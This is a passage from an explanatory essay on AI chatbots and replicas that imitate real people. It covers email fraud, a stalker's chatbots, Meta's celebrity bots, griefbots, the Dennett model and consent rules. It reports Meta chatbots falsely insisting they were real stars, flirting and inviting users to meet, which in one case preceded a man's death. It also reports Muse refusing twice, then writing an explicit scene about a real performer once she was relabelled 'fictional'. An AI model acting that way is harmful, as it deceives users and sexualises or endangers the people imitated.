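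Participants mentioned the style of the message in 46 per cent of their explanations, as often as they mentioned its relevance to their work. They cited style slightly more often as a reason for doubt than for trust. One participant took stock phrases like "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam, and plain Llama opened its emails with that phrase in the Panza study. Another trusted a casual message because it was typical of the office. A fraudster could learn an office's tone from the emails of anyone who works there, and so may get some of the benefit of sounding right without a sample of the impersonated person's writing.

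A fraudster who imitates someone's writing style perfectly still has to ask for the password or the payment, and that request often gives the fraud away. Of 161 comments on the requested action, 123 were negative, as were 58 of the 62 on the choice of channel. Several participants said that a real colleague would have called or used the company's chat program.

Accurate personal details also made people who wouldn't have clicked less likely to report the email. The share who would have reported it fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, while the share who would have just deleted it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Deleting the email protects the recipient, but it doesn't alert security staff, who could warn others.

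### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's notices about fake officials don't include the number of victims or their total losses, but its Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes annual totals for broader categories. For 2024, it counted about $2.8 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal often poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, and about $406 million from criminals who posed as government officials.

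Neither total measures the losses from imitation. Business email compromise includes payments that criminals obtained through a hacked account or a lookalike address without imitating anyone's voice or writing style. A loss to a cloned voice and a loss to a forged invoice can end up in the same category. The totals also depend on victims filing complaints, and a company may keep quiet about a fraud that embarrasses it.

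Both figures also measure only financial losses, and impostors sometimes want something other than money. If a foreign minister had told the false Rubio something confidential, the harm could have been serious, but neither figure would have included it. The executives and lawyers whose voices the fraudsters imitated aren't counted as victims unless they lost money themselves.

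## Harassment through chatbots that pose as a real person

In those frauds, the fraudsters imitated an executive or lawyer to get someone else's money. A stalker imitates a person to hurt that person, and can cause that harm without deceiving anyone who knows them.

### The Florence prosecution

James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) that he harassed women from 2008 until 2024. He knew the women. He broke into their accounts, altered photographs to make the women look nude, published their addresses and opened accounts in their names. Prosecutors counted 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

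Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he also made at least three chatbots that posed as one of the women, on two platforms where users build characters that other people can talk to. According to court records quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, he gave the chatbots her name, picture, date of birth, home address, job, education, hobbies, usual clothes and facts about people close to her. If a visitor asked where she lived, the character could reply with her real address and an invitation to come over.

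One of the platforms offered unfiltered sexual chat and ran partly on a modified version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, which the Panza and Princeton researchers also used. The platform's rules banned pictures of real people, including people the user knew personally.

An investigator used subscriber records and a conversation with an administrator to work out what the chatbot could reveal. Prosecutors didn't say how many strangers had talked to the chatbots, and they didn't trace any particular message or visit to a chatbot. The woman received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers, but Florence had posted her name, picture or other details on at least 15 websites, and any of those sites could have prompted the messages and calls.

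### What a chatbot adds to a fake profile

Florence had impersonated women for years before he used chatbots to do it. In 2017 he posted an advertisement for casual sex that looked as if the same woman had written it. He also created a fake profile of another victim that listed invented sexual preferences and her real address.

When a stalker's fake profile of a woman attracts strangers, he can write every reply himself or publish her contact details so that they contact her directly. Harassing someone by hand takes a lot of work. According to the court records, Florence posted 128 images of one woman on a single forum a total of 687 times in just over a year.

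A harasser who sets up a chatbot doesn't have to reply to strangers himself. The chatbot can talk to many of them at once, at any hour, and will keep going after he loses interest or goes to jail unless the platform removes it. It also responds to each visitor individually, unlike a fake profile, which shows everyone the same text. It can flirt with a man for half an hour before he asks for the victim's address, so the answer seems like a personal invitation. The victim may find a fake profile by searching for her own name, but she can't see what a chatbot has told someone in a private conversation.

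Florence hardly needed to imitate the woman's writing style accurately, because the strangers had never met her and had nothing to compare the replies with. Prosecutors describe him giving the chatbots facts and pictures, but none of her own messages. An accurate imitation would have defeated his purpose, because the real woman would have told the strangers to go away.

Users of a site for AI characters presumably knew that a program was answering. They could still have believed that the woman had made the character herself, or that she wanted them to visit her. A notice that the chatbot was an AI would not have corrected either belief, so it would have done little to protect her.

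Iofinova and colleagues warned that an acquaintance with 75 of someone's emails could imitate that person. Florence was also an acquaintance, and in several cases a trusted friend, but his chatbots were dangerous because of what he knew about the woman's life. A victim's writing style would matter more if a stalker wanted to deceive people who knew her. In 2013, Florence used a false Facebook account in another victim's name to befriend her friends and classmates, who then saw altered photographs of her. A chatbot trained on a victim's messages could also talk with her friends and classmates.

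### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Florence in September 2024. In January 2025 he agreed to plead guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, which agents had found on his hard drive. Each cyberstalking count carried up to five years in prison and the child pornography count up to 20, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*).

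He entered the plea in April 2025. On 23 July, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). The prosecutor had asked for nine years. The defence had asked for 57 months, citing his remorse and lack of earlier trouble with the law, the Plymouth Independent reported.

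Prosecutors didn't need a law about chatbots because the federal cyberstalking offence covers a course of conduct that causes substantial emotional distress, whatever software the offender uses. The defendant's sentence doesn't show how a court would punish the use of chatbots alone, since they were one method among many and targeted one of the seven women in the charges. Someone who made a single chatbot and did nothing else would be harder to convict, because the offence requires a course of conduct.

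Imprisoning Florence didn't remove what he had posted. Many of the women were still hearing from strangers when he was sentenced. Some of the false accounts were still public in February 2025, and Twitter had refused to take one of them down. One woman became nervous about going to the grocery store because somebody there might think they had talked to her online.

### A murdered teenager on Character.AI

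Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared on a new web page. The page was on Character.AI, where users create and share chatbots made from a picture, a short description and sometimes a voice recording. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the page had her full name, her yearbook photograph and a button for visitors to start a chat.

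The chatbot's biography falsely described Jennifer, in the present tense, as a video game journalist. Her father suspected that a program had generated the biography and confused her with her uncle, Brian Crecente, who founded the video game news site Kotaku. He did not investigate the user who had made the chatbot, and nothing published shows whether that person meant to hurt anyone.

Her father never talked to the chatbot, but he was distressed that it existed and that a company might be making money from his daughter's name. Bereaved relatives sometimes build such replicas themselves, but whoever made this one had not asked the family.

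He emailed Character.AI, and his brother complained publicly on X. The company replied to his brother the same day, saying that the chatbot broke its rules against impersonation and that the company was deleting it. According to the Daily Dot (2024), the chatbot had received 69 inquiries by then, compared with more than 20 million for the service's most popular characters.

The removal was fast, but it depended on a father who had an alert for his daughter's name because he ran a charity in her memory. A family without such an alert might never have found the page. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected that Character.AI banned such chatbots but removed them only after someone they had hurt complained. A spokesperson said the company also looked for violations itself and used blocklists. Its terms banned impersonating any person, yet the service hosted imitations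 of the rapper Nicki Minaj and of Elon Musk. Asked about such imitations, the spokesperson said the company investigated reports of impersonation.

Drew Crecente also demanded that Character.AI stop anyone from recreating his daughter as a chatbot. A list of forbidden names might do that, but it can't include every private person in advance. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) alerted the company to chatbots of Sewell Setzer III, another teenager who had died, and whose death a civil suit blamed on Character.AI. The company removed those chatbots as well and said it was adding to its blocklist to prevent more.

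### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Character.AI could blame an unknown user, but at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, an employee made some of the unauthorised imitations. Reuters spent several weeks in 2025 testing celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms, and KSL carried its report as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Reuters found dozens, including imitations of Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a product leader in the company's generative AI division had made at least three, two of which imitated Swift.

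The chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars. They made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them, and one of the Swift chatbots invited him to her home in Nashville. When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots imitating adults produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. A chatbot that imitated a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

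People had interacted with the employee's chatbots more than 10 million times. That total includes characters she had invented, such as a dominatrix, so it doesn't show how many people talked to the false Swift. Meta said she had made the chatbots for product testing.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any images of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's rules. Those rules also banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies, and some had no label. Shortly before Reuters published, Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

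Meta's internal guidelines did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting that users meet them, according to The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI*. Reuters had recently reported that one of Meta's chatbots asked a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York, and that he died after a fall on the journey. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner, and her agreement to the original persona did not protect the man from harm.

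These chatbots could also endanger the celebrities they imitate. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried about users who became attached to a chatbot that posed as a star. Stalkers were already a serious problem for his members, and some fans might act on what a chatbot had told them.

### Muse and the performer who tested it

Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer based in New York, that they practised talking to her with chatbots. In autumn 2026 she tested Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta offers to adults, to see what responses they might be getting. Cole (2026) describes the test for 404 Media in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*.

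Vanniall pretended to be a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. Muse first put together a description of her from public sources. The description included her complaint in a WIRED interview that Meta let Muse have sexual conversations while restricting the accounts of human performers. It also mentioned her struggle to get AI-generated fakes of herself taken down.

Muse agreed to play her in a friendly meeting but refused to make her a character who never said no. When Vanniall suggested that it use her professional material to infer what she would agree to, it refused again, writing, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." Yet it agreed to play an identical, supposedly fictional version of her, and with light prompting it produced an explicit scene in which the character encouraged every advance.

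Vanniall chose the setting because a drunken fan at a real convention had tried to pull her towards the bathrooms and had let go only when she mentioned calling security. She wanted to know whether Muse would stop a similar scene or tell the fan that he was behaving badly, and it did neither.

*Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (Cole, 2026) reports that Vanniall objected mainly to what such a fan might learn. In the scene, he asked how to talk to women, and the program showed him a woman who welcomed everything. "Women aren't like this, no one is like this," Vanniall said. Her appearances are public, so he would know where to find her.

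Cole repeated the test and got a similar result. Two people's tests don't show how often Muse behaves this way, and neither person traced a real fan's conduct to a chatbot. Cole also reports that Muse later generated a confession that it had known it was crossing a major line. This is weak evidence of why Muse produced the scene, because a model can generate a plausible confession whether or not it is true.

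Meta had defended Muse's sexual conversations the month before. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) summarises replies that two Meta spokespeople gave WIRED in October. Daniel Roberts said that adults could choose such conversations and that Meta did not block lawful adult behaviour. Tracy Clayton distinguished an adult's private chat with an AI from promoting sexual services on a social network. Both were answering questions about sexual chat in general, so Meta's position on a sexual imitation of a real woman is unclear from their replies.

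Muse's terms forbid nonconsensual intimate images and violations of other people's privacy. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) noted that the investigation found images resembling real women. But most of Vanniall's complaint was about the text, and the ban on images doesn't clearly cover written scenes.

Muse was in some ways an improvement on the chatbots of 2025, because it refused twice and its user knew that a program was playing a part. But its imitations are harder to deal with because it creates them inside private conversations, while each of the earlier chatbots had a public page that a journalist could find and Meta could delete. Vanniall learned what Muse would write only because she tested it herself.

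### Who made the personas, and who could stop them

| Case | Who made the persona | Who may have been deceived | Who was hurt | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence's chatbots, 2023–24 | A stalker who knew the woman | Strangers who thought she wanted visitors | The woman | The two platforms; prosecutors could stop Florence |
| Jennifer Crecente, 2024 | An unidentified user | Visitors who believed the biography | Her family | Character.AI |
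| Celebrity chatbots, 2025 | Users and a Meta employee | Users who believed they were talking to a star | Celebrities shown in intimate images without permission | Meta |
| Muse, 2026 | The user and Muse, during a chat | Probably nobody, about who was replying | Vanniall | Meta, or a user who ended the chat |

None of the people imitated could delete the imitation. They or their families had to persuade a company to act, and some were much better placed than others. In July 2026, Meta released an image generator that by default let users make pictures from public Instagram accounts. SAG-AFTRA, the talent agency CAA and several actors protested, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days, according to *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026). Vanniall had no such organisation behind her complaint about Muse. Cole reports that since speaking out, she has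 faced more restrictions on her own Instagram and Facebook accounts than ever. She'd had trouble with her accounts before, and the timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing her.

None of the makers is known to have supplied writing samples like those used in the Panza and Princeton experiments. Swift and Vanniall had public personas for a model to draw on, while Crecente's chatbot had little more than a name, a photograph and some incorrect information. Better imitation from a few messages would therefore make little difference to this kind of harassment. These personas needed to be recognisable, and users were attracted to the sexual ones mostly by things the real people would never have agreed to.

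### Parody and fan fiction

A rule against writing as a real person without permission would harm legitimate satire and fiction. Satirists invent statements by politicians, few of whom would approve the best satire. Novelists invent conversations for historical figures. Fans write stories, many of them romantic or sexual, about living musicians and actors, and share them with readers who know the events are made up. A labelled chatbot can do similar things, and letting the reader reply doesn't by itself make it abusive.

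People tolerate these traditions because the audience knows that the source person didn't write the words, and because the writer uses the person to make a point or tell a story. Parody usually also depends on the audience recognising what it exaggerates.

The defence clearly doesn't cover Florence's chatbots. He put a woman's real address into a character built to invite strangers to her home, and calling it fiction wouldn't have made her safer. The Crecente chatbot had no visible joke or story. Its page presented a murdered private individual as a friendly expert on video games, and a visitor who didn't recognise her name would have had no reason to think the biography was false.

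Meta explicitly relied on parody. But a parody label on a character's page is little use if the character then insists that it really is Taylor Swift, and flirting with a fan in her name isn't commentary on her. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford University, doubted that the legal protection for imitations would apply. California bars people from using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with an exception for work that creates something entirely new. Lemley thought these chatbots simply used the stars' images. No court had ruled on them. Other celebrity chatbots might have a better claim to protection. One that mocked Swift's lyrics and readily identified itself as a program, for example, would be much closer to ordinary parody.

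Muse is the hardest case to judge. An adult who privately writes a sexual story about a performer doesn't deceive anybody, and most people would leave the writer alone even if they found the story distasteful. It isn't obvious why that should change if a chatbot helps write it. Meta's argument about private conversations between adults and an AI is somewhat persuasive here.

Vanniall anticipated the argument that the conversation was only a fantasy, and answered that the fan in her test had asked for practice. Someone who rehearses meeting a real woman at a convention she will attend is using the imitation to predict how she'll behave, and the prediction is wrong about whether she'll consent. Labelling the character "fictional" didn't correct this, because Muse's character was otherwise identical to Vanniall. A company could allow fan fiction and still have its model refuse to rehearse sexual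 encounters with identifiable people. Muse's first two refusals suggest that the model could already tell the two apart.

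## Replicas made with permission, from a living philosopher to the dead

Vanniall had to test Muse herself to learn what it would write as her, but researchers asked Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, for permission before they built a model of him. He could also tell them what he thought of its answers.

### The Dennett model

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on Dennett's books and articles. The researchers chose him partly because he was alive and could say whether the model had understood him. Strasser pointed out in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that nobody can ask Kant the same question.

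The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the same ten to the model. They kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work got 51 per cent right, although the researchers had predicted 80 per cent. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than his. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 ordinary participants, who only had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

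The experts picked Dennett's answer only 51 per cent of the time, but they were choosing from five answers, which is harder than choosing from two. Suppose they found his answer a fixed number of times as convincing as each of the machine's four. To be chosen 51 per cent of the time, it would have to be about 4.2 times as convincing, because 4.2/(4.2 + 4) is about 0.51. It would then be chosen over a single machine answer about 81 per cent of the time. The assumption is crude, since some of the machine's answers were better than others, but it suggests that the experts could tell Dennett's answers from the machine's fairly well.

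Panza's instructions already included the content of each email, but the Dennett model had to generate the argument as well as the prose. When such a model makes a mistake, it can attribute a view to a philosopher that he never held, in sentences that sound like his.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and replicas no longer require books' worth of a person's writing. In 2024, Park and colleagues built replicas of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The replicas matched people's questionnaire answers about as consistently as the people matched their own answers when asked again later. Maier and colleagues found that by 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could get most of the way to a private person's style from one short text. A researcher can therefore build a replica of someone who isn't well known in an afternoon, which may be less time than it takes to ask for permission.

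### Dennett's case against counterfeit people

In May 2023, Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic calling for a legal ban on making or passing along what he called counterfeit people. He meant any artificial person who can pass for real online, including invented ones. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

Dennett's argument was mainly political. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that companies and governments that can fill people's attention with counterfeits can distract them and play on their fears until they go along with their own subjugation. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, reproduces that passage and calls the proposal sensible. Dennett hoped to borrow from the methods that keep forged banknotes rare, including a compulsory watermark.

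This argument still applies when the person imitated has given permission. A politician could agree to a replica that phones a million voters and lets each of them think the politician has called personally. Those voters would be dealing with the kind of counterfeit that Dennett feared.

It is less clear how Dennett's argument applies to his own replica. A ban on making counterfeit people might have covered it, but a ban on passing them off as real would not have, because the researchers were open about what it was. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's experience with the project may have contributed to his alarm.

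Readers can mistake a replica's text for the real person's writing if it isn't labeled. Someone could copy a paragraph by the Dennett model into an essay without saying where it came from. While Dennett was alive, a doubtful reader could have asked him whether he wrote it. He died in April 2024, so a reader would now have to search his published work for a passage he may never have written.

Dennett's argument is strong against replicas that hide what they are. The false Rubio and Florence's chatbots fit his description well, though the harm was on a much smaller scale than the collapse of democracy he warns about. His argument is weaker against a labelled replica in a seminar, where students can learn from it and nobody mistakes the program for the professor.

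### Chatbots of the dead

GPT-3 also powered an early version of Project December, a website where users build chatbots of anyone they choose. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau used it to imitate his fiancée Jessica, who had died eight years earlier. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2021 that he gave the program a short description of her and samples of her old messages. Prompting with these examples, without anything like the Dennett archive, was enough to give him long, emotional conversations.

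OpenAI later cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, reportedly because the site had broken OpenAI's safety guidelines. The site moved to its own technology and continued to offer simulations of the dead for a small fee. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes OpenAI's policy in 2023, under which a chatbot that simulated another person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", unless the person was a historical public figure. A label could therefore replace consent, although it protects the chatbot's user and not the person being imitated.

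CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026 that startups were also making such replicas, using emails, photos and voice recordings. CBS spoke to Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder who had lost his sister more than ten years earlier. His family spent years on bake sales and charity runs to pay for a volunteer project in her memory, and he thought technology ought to be able to help people in that position. People have long wanted to make something lasting, and those who buy these replicas aren't necessarily confused about death.

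Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, invented three services to explore what could go wrong. In one story, Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to a free app. The replica reproduces Laura's dialect and typing errors, but one evening, while Bianca is cooking from her grandmother's recipe, it advises her to order the dish from a delivery company. When she wants to say a proper goodbye to it, she finds that she can delete her account but not the replica. In another, a dying mother trains a replica for her eight-year-old son, and it later starts describing how they will soon meet in person. In the last, a dying man called Henry secretly prepays for a replica of himself to run for twenty years. After the funeral, it sends his adult children a stream of messages, and the company refuses to switch it off because its contract is with Henry.

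These stories are useful because in each one somebody has agreed to something and that agreement isn't enough, but they are not evidence of how often such harms occur. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that services admit only adults, explain the risks before a conversation starts, and provide a respectful way to retire a replica. They also propose "mutual consent", meaning that both the person imitated and the people meant to talk to the replica should agree. A service should therefore not send anyone uninvited messages from a replica of a dead relative.

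Barbeau was an adult and chose to have the conversations, so he meets half of that test. Jessica died before such services existed and could not have agreed. For cases like hers, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would have the service ask users questions, such as whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person wanted to be remembered. This safeguard is weak because users can click past the questions. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska prefer it to a ban on recreating friends and family, which Öhman and Floridi had proposed, partly because a company could hardly verify a dead person's consent. But a service could recreate only people who had registered their consent while alive. It would then lose most of its present customers, which is probably a bigger obstacle than verification.

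### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video of an AI replica of him. The video opened with a disclosure that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice. Speaking as Pelkey, the replica then told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness.

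His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. Her husband and a friend used AI to make the moving face and the voice. Wales had not forgiven Horcasitas and wanted the maximum sentence, but she tried to write what her brother would have said. The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video and said he heard the forgiveness in it. He gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors requested.

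Pelkey's sister, Wales, guessed at his opinions, so no language model had to. She probably guessed better than a model would have, and she took care to keep her own anger out of it. The difficulty is that a listener could still come away with the impression that Pelkey had forgiven his killer, even though the opening notice told the court that the picture and voice were artificial. If Wales had told the court herself that her brother would have forgiven his killer, everyone would have understood this as a sister's belief.

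There is a good case for allowing it anyway. The jury had already reached its verdict, Arizona gives victims' families a lot of freedom in how they address a court, and judges are used to hearing grief. Nothing suggests the video misled Lang about how it was made. The defence lawyer did say an appeals court might question Lang's reliance on it. The video would be much harder to justify at trial, because the defence could not cross-examine the man on the screen about what he saw.

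### Replies in the user's own name

Ruth has agreed to let a program answer her texts, but her brother doesn't know about it, whereas the court in the Pelkey case knew it was watching a recreation of a man who had never agreed to one.

Few people who send messages drafted by a model will think they have anything to disclose. A reply sent through OpenAI's plugin for text messages arrives under the user's name like any other. If Ruth reads a draft and changes a word before sending it, she will reasonably regard it as her message, much as Baumler and colleagues' participants felt that their edited drafts sounded like them.

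People have also long used other people's words. Secretaries write letters, and greeting cards come with printed verse. Recipients mostly know this, so a constituent doesn't expect a minister to have typed every letter. But a man who texts his sister expects her to write the reply herself.

The purpose of the message also matters. If the program accepts an invitation to lunch on Sunday and Ruth turns up, her brother has lost very little. If he texts that his marriage is ending and the program answers with four kind sentences in lower case, he will believe that Ruth read his message and thought about it, when she may not have seen it yet. Ruth could solve most of this problem by reading each draft before it is sent, but that would remove much of the convenience.

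### Whose agreement a replica needs

Ruth's brother also complains that half the messages in her phone are his. The program uses his messages to answer him, and it can also use them to answer their mother.

Third parties' words can enter a replica through fine-tuning on chats or through a retrieval store, which may return a friend's words almost verbatim. Shi and colleagues used chats with people who had agreed to this. Getting consent was easier with 12 volunteers than it would be for a company with millions of customers.

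| Replica | Did the source person agree? | Did the recipients know or agree? | Whose other messages were in the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett model | Yes | Participants knew that four of the five answers were artificial | Little or no private correspondence, since it used published work |
| Jessica on Project December | No, she had died | Barbeau built it himself | Barbeau supplied her old messages |
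| Pelkey video | No, his family decided | The court knew | None; his sister wrote the script |
| Henry's replica (invented) | Yes, he made it | His children had no say | The story doesn't say |
| Ruth's phone (invented) | Yes | Her brother didn't know | Her brother's, without asking him |

Mutual consent covers the source person and the recipient, but not other people whose messages are in the archive. Bianca uploaded only what her grandmother Laura had sent her. If she had uploaded everything on Laura's phone, the replica might have revealed what an aunt once told Laura in confidence about Bianca.

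Requiring permission from everyone who wrote to a person would make most replicas impossible, and it seems excessive for a note about train times. A developer could instead train only on that person's own words and keep other people's messages out of the retrieval store. The replica would probably answer less well, because half of each conversation would be missing. That loss seems acceptable when the replica is only a convenience, but a researcher with willing volunteers has less reason to accept it.

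### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a more general test for what they call digital duplicates. They say that making and using a replica is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The source person has given informed consent and can withdraw it.
- The replica does some good, even if only a little.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
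- Somebody has taken reasonable steps to limit the harm it could do.
- The situation isn't one that calls for the real person.

Danaher and Nyholm think it was permissible to make the Dennett model, because Dennett agreed to particular uses and had a chance to see the replica and veto it. They leave open whether making it was a good idea.

Ruth's phone fails the condition about openness, and on bad days it also fails the one about real presence. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a man who sends a replica to chat with his spouse each evening because he is busy. The spouse wants his attention, which a good imitation of his conversation doesn't provide. They accept that such expectations vary. Hiring mourners for a parent's funeral would seem disrespectful in many places, but it showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan. Perhaps Ruth's brother will one day find it normal to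 arrange lunch with her phone, but he would still have to know that he was doing so.

Jessica's chatbot and the Pelkey video both fail the consent condition. Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period before anyone may replicate the recently dead without their prior agreement, perhaps like the 70 or so years that copyright often lasts after death. But they claim only that meeting their conditions is sufficient for a replica to be permissible, not that it is necessary, so the private chatbot that Barbeau made while grieving could fail them and still be acceptable. The principle therefore gives a clear answer about Dennett's replica, which was never very troubling, but a much less definite one about Barbeau's chatbot.

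Some critics will feel that Danaher and Nyholm's position is too strict about private play, because someone who may throw darts at a picture of their boss should also be allowed to build a replica of the boss to shout at. Danaher and Nyholm reply that a replica takes far more personal data than a picture and is unlikely to stay private. Their point about data is reasonable, but privacy depends on the software, and a replica that runs on one person's laptop may be as private as a picture on a dartboard.

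*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies the five conditions to replicas of Holocaust survivors, which museums and teachers could use to let people ask a witness questions. An invented answer would be a serious fault, because it could enter the historical record as testimony. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) favors a framework based on harm and proportionality, in which permission, openness and authenticity can matter more in medicine, for example, than in entertainment. Schwitzgebel, who helped build the Dennett model, is a co-author. This framework suits hard cases better than a fixed list does, but two people could apply it to the Pelkey video and reach opposite conclusions.

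### China's rules for digital humans

On 3 April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for digital humans. The draft defines these as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*).

The draft would require a prominent label on every digital human and ban making one from another person's information without consent (The Express Tribune, 2026). It would also ban using digital humans to get past identity checks or to offer "virtual intimate relationships" to people under 18. Providers would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model someone, and would have to delete personal information if that consent were withdrawn, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative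 Measures* (2026).

The consultation closed on 6 May. In July, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) still listed the regulator as processing the responses, so the proposals were not yet law. Separate measures on AI services that interact like a human took effect on 15 July, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes.

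Chinese courts have acted ahead of the regulator. The country's Civil Code protects a person's name, image and reputation, and in April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that recreating an identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that apply the same principle to recognisable digital replicas, including cloned faces and voices. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a user who deliberately gets a system to produce harmful infringing content can be liable, and so can a provider that learns of such content and doesn't act in time.

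The draft would forbid building a digital human of Vanniall without asking her, and would require a label on the Pelkey video. It would probably not cover Ruth's phone, which has no face and sends only text. The court's guidelines are broader, but Xinhua's examples are also faces and voices, so it is unclear whether the guidelines would help someone whose emails had been imitated.

### Changing one's mind

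A person who agrees to a replica can't foresee everything it will say. Someone who signs a release for a recording can listen to it first, but a replica keeps producing new sentences for as long as it runs. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* describes the problem as people appearing in situations they have neither experienced nor authorised. This is a strong reason to let people withdraw consent, and to ask them again before a replica is used for a new purpose, as Danaher and Nyholm recommend.

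How completely a developer can honour a withdrawal depends on how the replica works. If it relies on prompting or retrieval, deleting the samples and stored messages removes most of what made it personal. If it was fine-tuned, the developer must delete the fine-tuned version or retrain it without that person's texts. Ruth's brother could force the developer to retrain her replica by withdrawing only his own messages. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people have made. Danaher and Nyholm compare this to music piracy, and suspect that controlling the harm a replica can do will be the hardest of their conditions to meet.

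Now that Dennett has died, he can't approve new uses of his replica or object to old ones. On a cautious reading, his consent covers only what he agreed to in his lifetime, so a publisher who wanted the model to write a new Dennett book would not have permission.

### What heirs can decide

Relatives often know better than anyone what a dead person would have wanted, and Wales plainly knew her brother well. But her agreement was evidence of his wishes and could not replace them. Relatives also have their own wishes, and one may want comfort while another wants money. Henry's daughter at first liked hearing from his replica, while his son never opened the link.

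Hollanek was blunter in November 2025, when he told a Polish news agency that nobody can obtain consent from the dead and that the chatbots can speak in a person's name without approval (Polskie Radio, 2025). He also called the industry largely unregulated.

It makes sense to give heirs more power to stop a replica than to create one. Wrongly agreeing to a replica does more harm than wrongly refusing one, because a program may then spend years saying things in the dead person's name that they would have hated. China's Civil Code leans this way, because it lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take action over misuse of the person's name, likeness or reputation. Jennifer Crecente's father wanted the same power over the chatbot that used her name.

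If someone has refused in writing to be replicated, or has told their family "no chatbots", that should bind their heirs too. Missing her father doesn't give a daughter the right to overrule him. If the person left no instructions, a private replica that one consenting adult talks to and can switch off seems much easier to justify than one that appears in court or in advertisements. But the wishes of the dead shouldn't decide everything. Henry was entitled to leave his children a replica, but they should have been able to turn it off.

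## Whether the law protects a person's manner of writing

Dennett had agreed to a model that answered questions in his manner, but Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites its users' prose, began selling writing advice under the name of Julia Angwin, an American investigative journalist, without her consent. She learned about it from another journalist's article, published in March 2026, and two days later she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform.

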